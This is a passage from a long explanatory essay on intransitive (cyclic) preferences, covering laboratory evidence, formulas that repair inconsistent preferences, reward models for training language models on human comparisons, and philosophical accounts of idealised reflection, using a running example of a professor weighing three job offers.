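The results differ partly because the researchers counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected the rule. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43%, so most of the intentional violations came from people who hadn't selected the rule.

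There is a good case for counting people who declined the rule, since someone who rejects transitivity, breaks it and stands by their choices is the clearest example of an intentional violator. But declining the rule doesn't always mean rejecting it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck note, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to have it applied for them. If that person then carelessly makes cyclic choices and clicks through the last stage without changing anything, the violation counts as intentional. In the Bonn experiment, people had declined the rule from the start in 71% of all intentional violations and had changed their minds about it in the other 29%.

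Even among people who initially selected transitivity, the two experiments got very different results. In Ohio, people resolved 29 conflicts by either changing their choices to fit the rule or dropping the rule and keeping their choices. They dropped the rule in only two (7%). The closest comparable figure for Bonn is the 43%. The numbers are small, and Ohio counts conflicts while Bonn counts people, but the gap is still large.

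The choice of gambles could explain much of it. One set used in Bonn had the same payoffs, in euros, as the gambles that led the regretful gambler into a cycle. Someone who breaks transitivity on these gambles may have a reason for each choice and still find those reasons convincing on a second look. By contrast, Herweg and colleagues compare the gambles in the original experiment to optical illusions.

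But if regret were the reason, we would expect fewer intentional violations when people can't easily see what they would have won by choosing the other gamble. Herweg and colleagues tested this with another 112 people, using the plainer display from the original experiment, which lists each gamble's prizes and chances separately. Of these people, 45% broke transitivity, and 83% of the violations that could be classified were intentional. Evidently, many people kept their cycles for a reason other than regret, or for no reason.

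The other changes may also have mattered. Transitivity looks more sensible next to its opposite, and "rule" sounds more like an instruction than "choice assistant" does. Herweg and colleagues avoided the word "rule" partly because Germans have a reputation for following rules strictly. Seeing all their choices together may have helped some people notice that they broke the rule repeatedly and didn't mind. Herweg and colleagues made all these changes at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

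### Asking people to rank the options

Benjamin and colleagues avoided stating any rule when they asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. Each student compared five investment plans, two at a time, in three formats. The plans determined how much money the student would have available to spend each year from the age of 65.

If a student's choices contained a cycle, the computer displayed a message that it couldn't rank those options, with an invitation for the student to rank them. The student could number them from best to worst or tick a box to decline.

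The clearest results come from 237 students who repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. Over the two sessions they received 591 of these requests and ranked the options in 431 cases (73%). Their choices contained 38.1% of the cycles the design could detect at the start, and 5.3% by the end of the second session.

These students were under less pressure to follow a rule, but the procedure gave them no way to defend a cycle. A numbered list is always transitive, and the instructions didn't allow ties. A student whose preferences among the plans still formed a cycle after reflection could only decline to rank them. When students reviewed pairs of choices that broke other principles, they could say it made sense to choose differently in the two cases, and they made their choices consistent only 46% of the time.

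For those pairs, Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether people change their answers just because someone asks about them. They mixed in pairs of choices that were already consistent, and students changed these only 1.9% of the time. They had no equivalent check for the requests to rank options.

When students declined to rank the options, the most common reason they gave was not knowing which they preferred (46% of the time), followed by the options being equally good (15%) and the choice being too hard (14%). Some of these cycles may therefore have come from gaps in the students' preferences, like the graduate's between law and music. If a student with a gap had agreed to rank the options, the list would have been transitive but would have included preferences the student didn't have.

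Most of the improvement in consistency had disappeared by the second session, a few weeks later. The average number of cycles per student, out of a possible three, fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session. It was back up to 0.8 when the students returned, and then fell to 0.2. The students' final choices in the two sessions agreed with each other slightly more often (72%) than their initial choices did (68%), which suggests that reconsidering brought them a little closer to a settled view.

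One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Students chose differently between two plans depending on whether they had already turned down a safe investment, in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues think the students may have been anticipating regret, although a simple model of how the safe option might affect attitudes to risk didn't fit the results. If regret was the reason, these students still cared about missed chances after thinking about it, and an idealisation that ignored this would distort their values.

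Before making any choices, the students also read about a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes form a cycle. Asked whether they could ever imagine feeling this way, 54% said yes. Their answers were almost unrelated to how many cycles they went on to produce. The 54% is a reason for caution about the 83% who selected transitivity in Ohio, because people may like transitivity as a general rule and still be able to imagine exceptions.

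### Endorsement, deference and fatigue

People who change their choices may have thought about transitivity and decided they want to satisfy it, or they may be deferring to a rule because an experimenter showed it to them. People who change nothing may just be tired.

Fatigue seems to play a part. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices for a given rule and 40% the last time, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to the rule. They selected more rules, faced more conflicts, and left 33% unresolved the first time and 65% the last. Someone who is too tired to correct a mistake can therefore appear to be standing by a preference. Fatigue can't explain why people correct their choices, because leaving them alone takes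 less effort.

A more serious worry is that people change their choices out of deference. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's principle. It says that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third gamble. People who had selected this rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. The rate was the same for people who had selected and broken the opposite rule. We would expect the rates to differ if people had been thinking about the merits of each rule.

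The same experiment included a cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if careful thinkers were more likely to see their violations as mistakes, although a short test is only a rough measure of how carefully someone thinks.

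Some of this has a more charitable explanation. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". Someone who barely prefers one gamble to another may sensibly let a rule decide, but they would then be settling a close call, not discovering what they had wanted all along. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar split when students explained why they had made pairs of choices consistent. In 46% of cases the students said they had made a mistake, but in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted.

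The results for transitivity look less like deference than those for independence. Nobody in the Ohio laboratory changed their choices to fit the opposite of transitivity, but only about a dozen people there selected that rule. The Cornell students gave up most of their cycles without seeing any rule, but their only other option was to decline to answer.

The evidence suggests that many people want their choices between gambles to be transitive and will usually correct a cycle caused by carelessness. It is much less clear that they would correct a cycle when they have a reason for each preference in it. In the Bonn experiment, which came closest to testing this, most of the participants who could be classified kept their cycles.

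We also can't infer which ranking someone would accept from their endorsement of the rule. The transitivity rule in these experiments used two choices to determine a third. For Mr. S., the result would depend on which two choices came first, and it would always reverse one of his preferences. Participants selected the rule while looking at coloured circles and may not have realised that it could reverse their preferences.

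### From small gambles to deeper values

The prizes in these experiments went up to $30 in Ohio and €60 in Bonn. The Cornell students considered much larger sums, but the money was hypothetical and most of the students were more than 40 years from retirement. Someone who reverses a preference between two small gambles gives up very little, so even a weak wish to be consistent could change their mind.

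People might behave differently when a preference is part of how they want to live. Someone comparing careers, or deciding how much pain a longer life is worth, has more reason to look for a mistake and may be more likely to find one, but also has more to lose by giving up the wrong preference. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

Temkin is only one case, but he has thought about the conflict in the spectrum argument for decades, not just for an hour in a laboratory, and he still can't bring himself to give up either transitivity or his judgements about pain. In the Ohio experiment, he would have been among those who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Fatigue or inattention might explain that response in the experiment, but neither explains Temkin's.

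## Making preferences consistent by calculation

When someone like Temkin still has cyclic preferences after years of reflection, anyone who wants a consistent record of his preferences has to produce it some other way. Economists and computer scientists have devised several formulas for this, but the formulas give different results even when applied to the same preferences.

Some methods need to know how strong each preference is. Suppose a higher rank is worth $700 a year to Mr. S., whether it is one step higher or two. The full professorship (A) pays $500 less than the associate professorship (B), which pays $500 less than the assistant professorship (C). He therefore prefers A to B by $200 and B to C by $200. But C pays $1,000 more than A, so he prefers C to A by $300.

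### Reversing as little as possible

One approach is to list every possible order of the jobs, add up the strengths of the preferences that each order reverses, and choose the order with the smallest total.

| Order, best first | Preferences reversed | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | A ≻ B | 2 |
| C, A, B | B ≻ C | 2 |
| A, B, C | C ≻ A | 3 |
| C, B, A | A ≻ B and B ≻ C | 4 |
| A, C, B | B ≻ C and C ≻ A | 5 |
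| B, A, C | A ≻ B and C ≻ A | 5 |

Two orders tie, and they put different jobs at the top, so a difference of a dollar a year would decide which job we recorded as Mr. S.'s favourite. If he preferred A to B by $201 instead of $200, the formula would give the order C, A, B, and if he instead preferred B to C by $201, it would give B, C, A.

The result also depends on how we measure the size of a change. If we counted reversed preferences and ignored their strengths, the order A, B, C would join the tie. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about a larger example, where the right repair depends on the chosen measure of distance. The blogger niplav (2023) compared two methods of repair on seven criteria and found that two of the criteria were incompatible. niplav aimed for preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected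 utility, including transitivity, but chose those axioms for convenience, without endorsing them as an ideal.

### Scoring by least squares

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a method called HodgeRank for large, incomplete sets of ratings, such as viewers' ratings of films. It is much faster to compute than the order with the fewest reversals, which quickly becomes impractical to find as the number of options grows. HodgeRank gives each option a score and makes the differences between scores match the strengths as closely as possible. For Mr. S., it minimises

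(s_A − s_B − 2)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 3)².

Because he has compared every pair, each job's score is its total lead over the other two, divided by three. A leads B by 2 and trails C by 3, so it scores −1/3. B trails A by 2 and leads C by 2, so it scores 0. C trails B by 2 and leads A by 3, so it scores 1/3. Ranking the jobs by score gives C, B, A, which reverses two of his three preferences. By the previous measure, this order changes his preferences more than any of the three orders that reverse only one.

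The scores also fit badly. They imply that he prefers C to A by 2/3, when he prefers it by 3, and they reverse his other two preferences. The squares of the original strengths add up to 17 (4 + 4 + 9), and the squares of the differences between scores add up to 2/3, so the scores capture about 4% of the total. The remainder is a cycle in which he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by 7/3 each.

Jiang and colleagues would not trust a ranking like this. They use the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability", and when it is large, they say one can't assign a reasonable overall ranking. They also warn that cycles need not come from error or noise, since even one person who judges options by several criteria may have cyclic preferences.

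HodgeRank is more useful when cycles occur only among similar options. Jiang and colleagues imagine a group of gourmets who can't consistently rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The method can separate these local inconsistencies from ones that run through the whole set. Similarly, Mr. S. might rank all three professorships far above unemployment, and his cycle among the professorships would be no reason to doubt that preference.

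### Dropping preferences instead of reversing them

A more cautious formula removes the preferences that conflict and leaves those pairs unranked. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, keeps X above Y only if two conditions hold for every option Z:

- if the person weakly prefers Z to X, they also weakly prefer Z to Y;
- if the person weakly prefers Y to Z, they also weakly prefer X to Z.

Mr. S.'s preference for A over B fails the first condition, because he prefers C to A but not to B. His other two preferences fail in the same way, so the transitive core leaves all three jobs unranked.

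Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions. Two of them, together with the requirement that the result be transitive, are enough to settle Mr. S.'s case. The rule must not depend on how we label the options, and it must never add a preference that the person didn't express. If we relabel A as B, B as C and C as A, the cycle stays the same, so a rule that keeps one of the three preferences must keep all three. But if it kept B over C and C over A, transitivity would require it to rank B at least as high as A, a preference Mr. S. never expressed. The rule therefore can't keep any of them.

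This argument leaves out the strengths of the preferences. C ≻ A is stronger than the other two, and someone who thinks this matters can reject the transitive core without rejecting transitivity.

A cautious method can also remove many judgements when reversing one would make the rest consistent. Under Muñoz's rule for 100 populations, each later population is better than every earlier one, except that the first is better than the last. Reversing that one judgement would produce a complete ranking. The transitive core instead leaves the first and last populations unranked against every other population, which removes 197 of the 4,950 judgements.

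In other cases the transitive core adds strict preferences. The coffee drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but the transitive core ranks three lumps of sugar above two and two above one. Nishimura counts results like this as a success because he assumes that people in such cases have a precise ranking and can't perceive small differences. But this drinker cares only about taste, so recording a strict preference between cups that taste the same would misrepresent the drinker's preferences.

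Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from choices and don't try to work out what the person really wanted. They say that someone unambiguously chooses X over Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available. To apply this to Mr. S., we need to know what he would choose if he were offered all three jobs.

| His choice from all three | Rankings that remain | Unranked pair |
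|---|---|---|
| A | A over B, B over C | A and C |
| B | B over C, C over A | A and B |
| C | C over A, A over B | B and C |

For example, a person might never choose B when A is available, and never choose C when B is available, so the relation ranks A above B and B above C. But if he chooses C when only A and C are available, and A when all three are, the relation leaves A and C unranked. It therefore isn't transitive, because transitivity would require A to rank above C.

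The relation is always acyclic, though. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If all three were available, A would rule out choosing B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A. But they have to choose something, so there can't be such a cycle. The same reasoning works for any number of options. The argument requires knowing what people would choose from larger menus, and Bernheim and Rangel show that if we look only at choices between pairs, the relation can contain a cycle.

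They also prove that their relation makes the most distinctions of any that never ranks another available option above one the person would choose. This respects people's choices, but it gives a lot of weight to what they choose from a particular menu. If Mr. S. had chosen C instead of A from the three jobs, the relation would have dropped his preference for B over C and kept his preference for C over A.

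Both cautious methods still give fairly definite advice. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied them to 102 students choosing between payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. Just over half of the students and all of the households had made inconsistent choices. For the inconsistent students, Bernheim and Rangel's relation left an average of 1.32 acceptable options per menu and the transitive core left 1.38. For the households, the figures were 1.31 and 1.60. But even a single remaining option may be the wrong one, and these data can't show whether people would have agreed with the advice.

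Another method, from *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018), finds the largest part of someone's preferences about gambles that satisfies both transitivity and the independence axiom. More data about Mr. S. would not tell us which method to use, because he has already told us every preference and how strong it is, and the formulas still give different results. Some put B first, some put C first and some leave the jobs unranked. To choose between them, we have to decide whether it is worse to reverse a preference or to drop it, and whether strong preferences should count for more. Those are judgements about how to treat Mr. S., and if he hasn't accepted them, applying any of these formulas overrides his preferences.

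### Training AI systems on comparisons

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human judgements. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers first use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

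The reward model usually relies on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, the probability that someone prefers X is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))).

The probability that one option is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first option leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible.

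Like a utility function, the model gives each option a single number, so it can't represent a cycle. The formula treats people's inconsistency from one comparison to the next as random variation around a fixed ranking. If most people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of scores can match all three results.

As with Condorcet's voters, this can happen even if everyone's preferences are transitive. Nishimura gives an example with three voters and four policies, which works just as well for three people rating four answers:

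| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Rater 2 | W | X | Y | Z |
| Rater 3 | Z | W | X | Y |

All three raters prefer X to Y. Two of the three prefer Y to Z, two prefer Z to W, and two prefer W to X, so the majority judgements form a cycle.

Suppose each rater compares every pair once and the developers pool the results. X wins 6 comparisons, W wins 5, Z wins 4 and Y wins 3. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores follow the number of wins, so the order is X, W, Z, Y. No rater has this ranking, and it reverses three of the six majority judgements. The fitted scores also imply that people prefer X to W about 59% of the time, but only one rater in three does. A language model trained to maximise the score would learn to give answer X, although most of the raters prefer W.

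### Modelling the cycle separately

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the single score but add a second part that can represent cycles. In their model, the strength of a preference for X over Y is

r(X) − r(Y) + v(X)ᵀ W v(Y).

Here v(X) and v(Y) are lists of numbers that the model learns for each answer, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when X and Y swap places. In the simplest case, we can picture each answer as an arrow on a clock face. The last term then depends on the angle between the arrows for X and Y, and three arrows at twelve, four and eight o'clock can form a cycle in which each answer beats the next one around the clock.

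The model makes the same kind of split as HodgeRank but keeps the cyclic part instead of treating it as a remainder. It could represent Mr. S.'s preferences exactly, with scores of −1/3, 0 and 1/3 for A, B and C, and arrows that add 7/3 to each preference in the cycle.

An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues prove that however many numbers it uses for each answer, it can't represent some cycles together with an answer that beats everything in the cycle. Adding a separate score solves this because the dominant answer can have a high score.

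On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models rate answers, their model did better than both the Bradley–Terry model and the earlier cyclic design. The gain was 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it as the base, and the advantage was clearest on questions with several equally good answers.

They then used it to train language models, starting with the scores and gradually adding the cyclic part. The goal was a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average. If we treat the strengths of Mr. S.'s preferences as the stakes, his equilibrium is a lottery with probabilities of 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. The lottery lets him choose a job without ranking them, though he might not want to leave his career to chance.

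Better test results show that the extra term helps predict people's comparisons, but not that anyone has cyclic preferences. The same pooled data could come from one person with a cycle or from several people whose transitive rankings disagree. If we recorded who made each comparison, we could represent the three raters by three ordinary rankings without repairing anyone's preferences, but this would not help Mr. S., whose own preferences are cyclic.

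### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Nishimura assumes that people have complete and transitive preferences, which their choices reveal imperfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this kind of assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this approach treats each of us as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts our choices. Nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks or why we should believe it has consistent preferences.

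One example is an experiment about coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend on which question the experimenters asked, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

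Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, but no comparable ranking exists for mugs, or for the snacks of someone who picks an apple after lunch and a Mars bar when hungry.

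Their objection applies to Mr. S. if he meant what he said about rank. All three of his preferences follow from one rule, that a higher rank is worth $700 however many steps it involves, so we can't uncover a consistent ranking by removing an error from one of them. If he had instead forgotten that A is two steps above C, we could correct that error.

The objection is much less of a problem for Bernheim and Rangel, who don't claim to recover anyone's true preferences. If the same student would take $5 instead of a mug but refuse to sell the mug for $5, and we count both choices, Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves the mug and the $5 unranked. The objection applies to least squares and least reversal if we call the result what the person really wants, but not if we use these methods only to summarise what the person told us.

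Infante and colleagues had criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman's endorsement of preference purification, and he replied in the same year. He questioned what he took to be their three claims: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that we have little evidence of what they are, and that policies should help people to choose instead of satisfying those preferences. He also distinguished his view from that of the behavioural economists, saying that he had defended purification as a way to measure welfare but had serious reservations about using it to steer people's choices. In a rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

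*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers defenders of purified preferences another way to avoid assuming that some part of the person already reasons perfectly. It argues that we can understand these preferences through structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. It treats consistency as a standard for judging preferences rather than a hidden fact about them.

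This answers the psychological part of the objection. Like the money-pump argument, though, it doesn't settle which of Mr. S.'s preferences to change, whereas an inner agent, if he had one, would have settled that.

### What a list of preferences leaves out

A different criticism is that preferences are the wrong thing to record. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. They build on a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticised what they call the preferentist approach. Smart and colleagues summarise this approach as assuming that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to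 preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference models impose mathematical conditions such as transitivity but contain nothing about where a preference came from or what justifies it. Someone who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Researchers have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under bad conditions, or by asking what people would want with full information. The paper replies that preferences alone don't determine which conditions are bad or how much information is enough, so these corrections depend on outside judgements about what is good for people.

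Mr. S.'s preferences show how much the missing reasons matter. His three strengths come from valuing a higher rank at $700 regardless of the number of steps. Suppose we learned that this was a rough shortcut for something more precise. Here are four possibilities:

| What matters to him | A and B | B and C | A and C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step in rank is worth $700 | A by $200 | B by $200 | A by $400 | A, B, C |
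| Only being a full professor is worth $700 | A by $200 | C by $500 | C by $300 | C, A, B |
| Only avoiding the lowest rank is worth $700 | B by $500 | B by $200 | C by $300 | B, C, A |
| Each step in rank is worth $350 | B by $150 | C by $150 | C by $300 | C, B, A |

Every row gives a transitive order, and the strengths add up correctly. The first three rows each keep two of Mr. S.'s original strengths and change only the third. The last row gives the same order as HodgeRank, but the calculation doesn't establish that he values each step at $350. If he values each step at $700, his order is A, B, C, and least squares has reversed it.

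Edelman and colleagues propose recording more of this structure in "thick models of value", which represent why people care about things and which values support others. They admit that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It would also require someone to decide what counts as a value and what is only a passing taste or an addiction, another judgement the person might reject.

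Knowing someone's reasons doesn't guarantee a transitive order either. Mr. S. may tell us that the $700 was never a shortcut, and that he cares about outranking the alternative, not about the number of steps. His reasons would then fully explain the cycle, and none of the four rows would describe what he wants.

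## Letting people settle the inconsistency themselves

Only Mr. S. can say whether the $700 he puts on a higher rank is a rough shortcut or exactly what he means, and he may not know until he has thought about it. Several accounts of value rely on this kind of reflection, but they differ on whether transitivity is a condition reflection must meet, a result it may produce, or a principle the person is free to reject.

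### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts from a person's considered judgements, the ones they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that fit those judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either, and they continue until the two agree. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and every judgement is open to revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls was writing about justice, but people can revise their preferences about jobs in the same way.

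Mr. S. would begin with his three preferences, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, and perhaps a fourth commitment, that preferences should be transitive. The preferences lead to a contradiction only when he adds this principle, because A ≻ B and B ≻ C then imply A ≻ C. He can remove the contradiction by giving up any of the four, including the principle. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* requires an acceptable equilibrium to be consistent and some of the beliefs in it to support others. But these requirements don't exclude Mr. S.'s cycle unless he already accepts transitivity.

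Some defenders of reflective equilibrium think that people should work out even the meaning of "consistency" during reflection. On any version of the method, a principle changes nothing until the person comes to believe it. Transitivity can therefore be a result of the method, but not a starting assumption.

Rawls also proposed discarding, at the outset, any judgement the person makes hesitantly. This could settle Mr. S.'s case too soon. If he is slightly unsure about C ≻ A, discarding it leaves A ≻ B and B ≻ C, and transitivity then implies A ≻ C before he has thought about what an extra $1,000 would buy. Joseph Raz objected that although people may be more likely to give up a hesitant judgement during reflection, this is no reason to discard it beforehand. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* also drops Rawls's requirement.

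### Smith's coherent desires

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) looks back on *The Moral Problem*, a book he published thirty years earlier. He argued there that an outcome is desirable if people would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. This required that they have no false beliefs about how to get what they wanted, and that their desires be suitably general and form a set that was as coherent and unified as possible.

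One of his conditions comes close to requiring transitivity. How strongly someone wants a means should be proportional to how strongly they want what it leads to and how confident they are that it will work. Suppose Mr. S. wants money and rank for their own sake, each with a fixed strength, and knows what every contract offers. The strengths then add up to a total for each contract, and ranking contracts by their totals can't produce a cycle. But he may want a higher rank than the other contracts offer, and how much that desire adds to a contract's total depends on the alternatives. Anyone who insists that each contract have a fixed total has to treat that desire as a defect.

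Sobel points out in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* that Smith also gives the idealised person a concern for a coherent and justified pattern of desires. If the actual Mr. S. doesn't mind his cyclic preferences, the idealisation gives him a concern he lacks. Transitivity is then nearly an input to the idealisation, because the idealised person cares about coherence by definition.

Smith saw that coherent people could still want very different things, so he added a requirement that everyone's desires converge once they are immune to criticism. He now thinks his answer was wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. But the original difficulty remains, because the orders A, B, C and C, B, A are equally coherent, and Mr. S. can't decide which to adopt on coherence alone.

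In his book, Smith, like Railton, treated the ideal self as an adviser, not as an example to copy. A Mr. S. whose preferences contained no cycle could safely keep bargaining with the dean, but he would advise the actual Mr. S. to sign something and leave.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky would have the AI first ask which desires a person wants it to take into account, and then predict what that person would want with more knowledge and thought. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. An AI could likewise ask Mr. S. whether he wants it to take into account his wish to outrank the alternative. If he is ashamed of that wish, the AI would leave it out, which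 may remove the cycle.

Yudkowsky neither requires nor promises transitivity, because he uses "coherence" mainly to mean agreement between people. The weight of a preference depends on its strength and clarity as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might offset a slight, muddled one among 60%. Mr. S.'s cycle would reduce his influence over which professorship is best, but his preference for any of them over unemployment would count in full.

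Yudkowsky has since explained that one person's extrapolated volition need not be coherent. The AI should act only on the coherent parts, and where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, it should keep acceptable options open. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as overlaying all the reflective equilibria humanity might reach and finding what has the most coherent support among them.

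A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It suggests four ways to help:

- give them the topping they would pick from all three;
- find out which topping they enjoy most;
- let them choose, and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous;
- work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular.

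If the last answer depends heavily on how someone explains the problem, the helper should fall back on one of the others. None of these requires the person to become consistent, and Arbital treats refusing to help until they do as a failure. The four suggestions can still conflict, since people don't always pick what they enjoy most. Enjoyment alone can't decide the choice, because a vegetarian who would love the taste of pepperoni still shouldn't get it.

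### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting them to be consistent. Another view, from work on AI alignment, is that each person's meta-preferences determine what counts as consistent for them. Suppose someone's favourite film changes with their mood. They would like fewer black moods and more control over their other moods, but they don't want a single favourite for all occasions. Their taste in films is then consistent by their own standard, though it would not be if they wanted a settled favourite.

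The approach is most useful when behaviour has several possible explanations. Someone who wants company on some days and solitude on others may have a bias, a genuine preference for a certain amount of company each week, or an underlying wish to feel connected. We would ignore much of what people want if we treated every such change as a bias, and mistake passing moods for values if we treated every one as a genuine preference. If we always looked for a simpler underlying wish, we might conclude that a drug that made people feel connected could replace their friends.

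On this view, transitivity is a choice. Mr. S. might want to be consistent about careers and not care whether he is consistent about pizza. But his wish to be consistent, a meta-preference, is also just a preference. He can't satisfy it together with his three preferences about the jobs, and it isn't obvious why it should take priority over them. His meta-preferences may also conflict, since he may want both to be consistent and to stay true to each comparison.

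If someone with cyclic preferences says he would rather lose one of them than keep the cycle, his wish to be consistent deserves some priority, because he has himself weighed losing a preference against remaining inconsistent. But as with the wide-scope requirement, this doesn't determine which preference he should give up.

### Mr. S. thinks it over

Suppose Mr. S. spends a month thinking about the contracts, with full information about all three posts and no prior commitment to transitivity. He might find that prestige matters less to him than he thought. If holding the higher-ranked of two posts is worth only $400 a year to him, a $500 difference in salary always outweighs it, and he ranks the posts C, B, A. If that value falls less and stays between $500 and $1,000, the higher rank still outweighs the small gaps in salary but not the large one, and the cycle remains.

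Alternatively, he might notice that small salary gaps add up. He has been treating $500 as a fair price for a better title, but paying it twice costs him the $1,000 he refuses to pay all at once. Suppose he is sure about that refusal, because the difference between being an assistant professor and a full professor is worth only $700 to him. The two steps in rank are then worth $700 together, so they can't both be worth more than $500.

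If enough of the $700 comes from escaping the lowest rank, his order is then B, C, A. If enough comes from reaching the highest rank, it is C, A, B. If the split is more even, it is C, B, A. He can tell by adding up the salaries that he has overvalued at least one step, but he has to think further to learn which.

He might also find that both reasons still hold. He wants more money, he wants to outrank the alternative, and each comparison still seems right when he looks at all three together. He would then have no ranking, even after thinking carefully.

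The order in which he considers the questions can also determine the result, even if his reasoning is valid. Suppose he believes that the values of the two steps in rank should add up. If he starts with the small gaps, he may reason that each step is worth more than $500, so two are worth more than $1,000, and he should prefer A to C. If he starts with the large gap, he may reason that two steps are worth less than $1,000, so at least one is worth less than $500, and he should give up A ≻ B or B ≻ C. In each case, he uses the judgements he accepted first as evidence against the others.

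Suppose, more simply, that he takes the three pairs one at a time, keeps his first two answers and lets transitivity supply the third. If he leaves A and C until last, he gets the ranking A, B, C. If he leaves A and B until last, he gets B, C, A, and if he leaves B and C, he gets C, A, B. Each ranking comes from two of the six possible question orders, so shuffling the questions at random would give him each ranking a third of the time.

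He can check for this by starting again with a different pair. If he has learned that a higher rank is worth only $400 to him, he should arrive at C, B, A whichever pair he starts with. If the ranking changes with the starting pair, it reflects the order of the questions more than his values.

### Different idealisations, different values

A person can reflect alone or with others, calmly or with strong feeling, and with more trust in general principles or in particular cases. These ways of reflecting may lead to different values. Anyone who defines a person's values as the result of ideal reflection therefore has to say which way is ideal. They can't pick the way that reaches the right values, because by their definition the right values are whatever ideal reflection reaches.

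Full information doesn't settle the matter. If some facts about the world can't determine how much Mr. S. should care about rank, more facts may not help.

We could let someone with intransitive preferences reflect in whatever way they now favour, but they may be torn about that too, or favour a method they would regret, such as making up their mind at once and never reopening the question. Using the method their idealised self would favour is circular, because we need a method to find out who that self is. Approval from the self that a method produces is also too easy a test to pass, since a cult's new members usually approve of the process that converted them.

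Examples meant to support idealisation can hide this problem. A tourist might prefer New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and keep paying to change her ticket. As with Mr. S.'s jobs, three different orders would each reverse just one of her preferences. New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third is only one of these, though it seems natural to say she would choose it on reflection.

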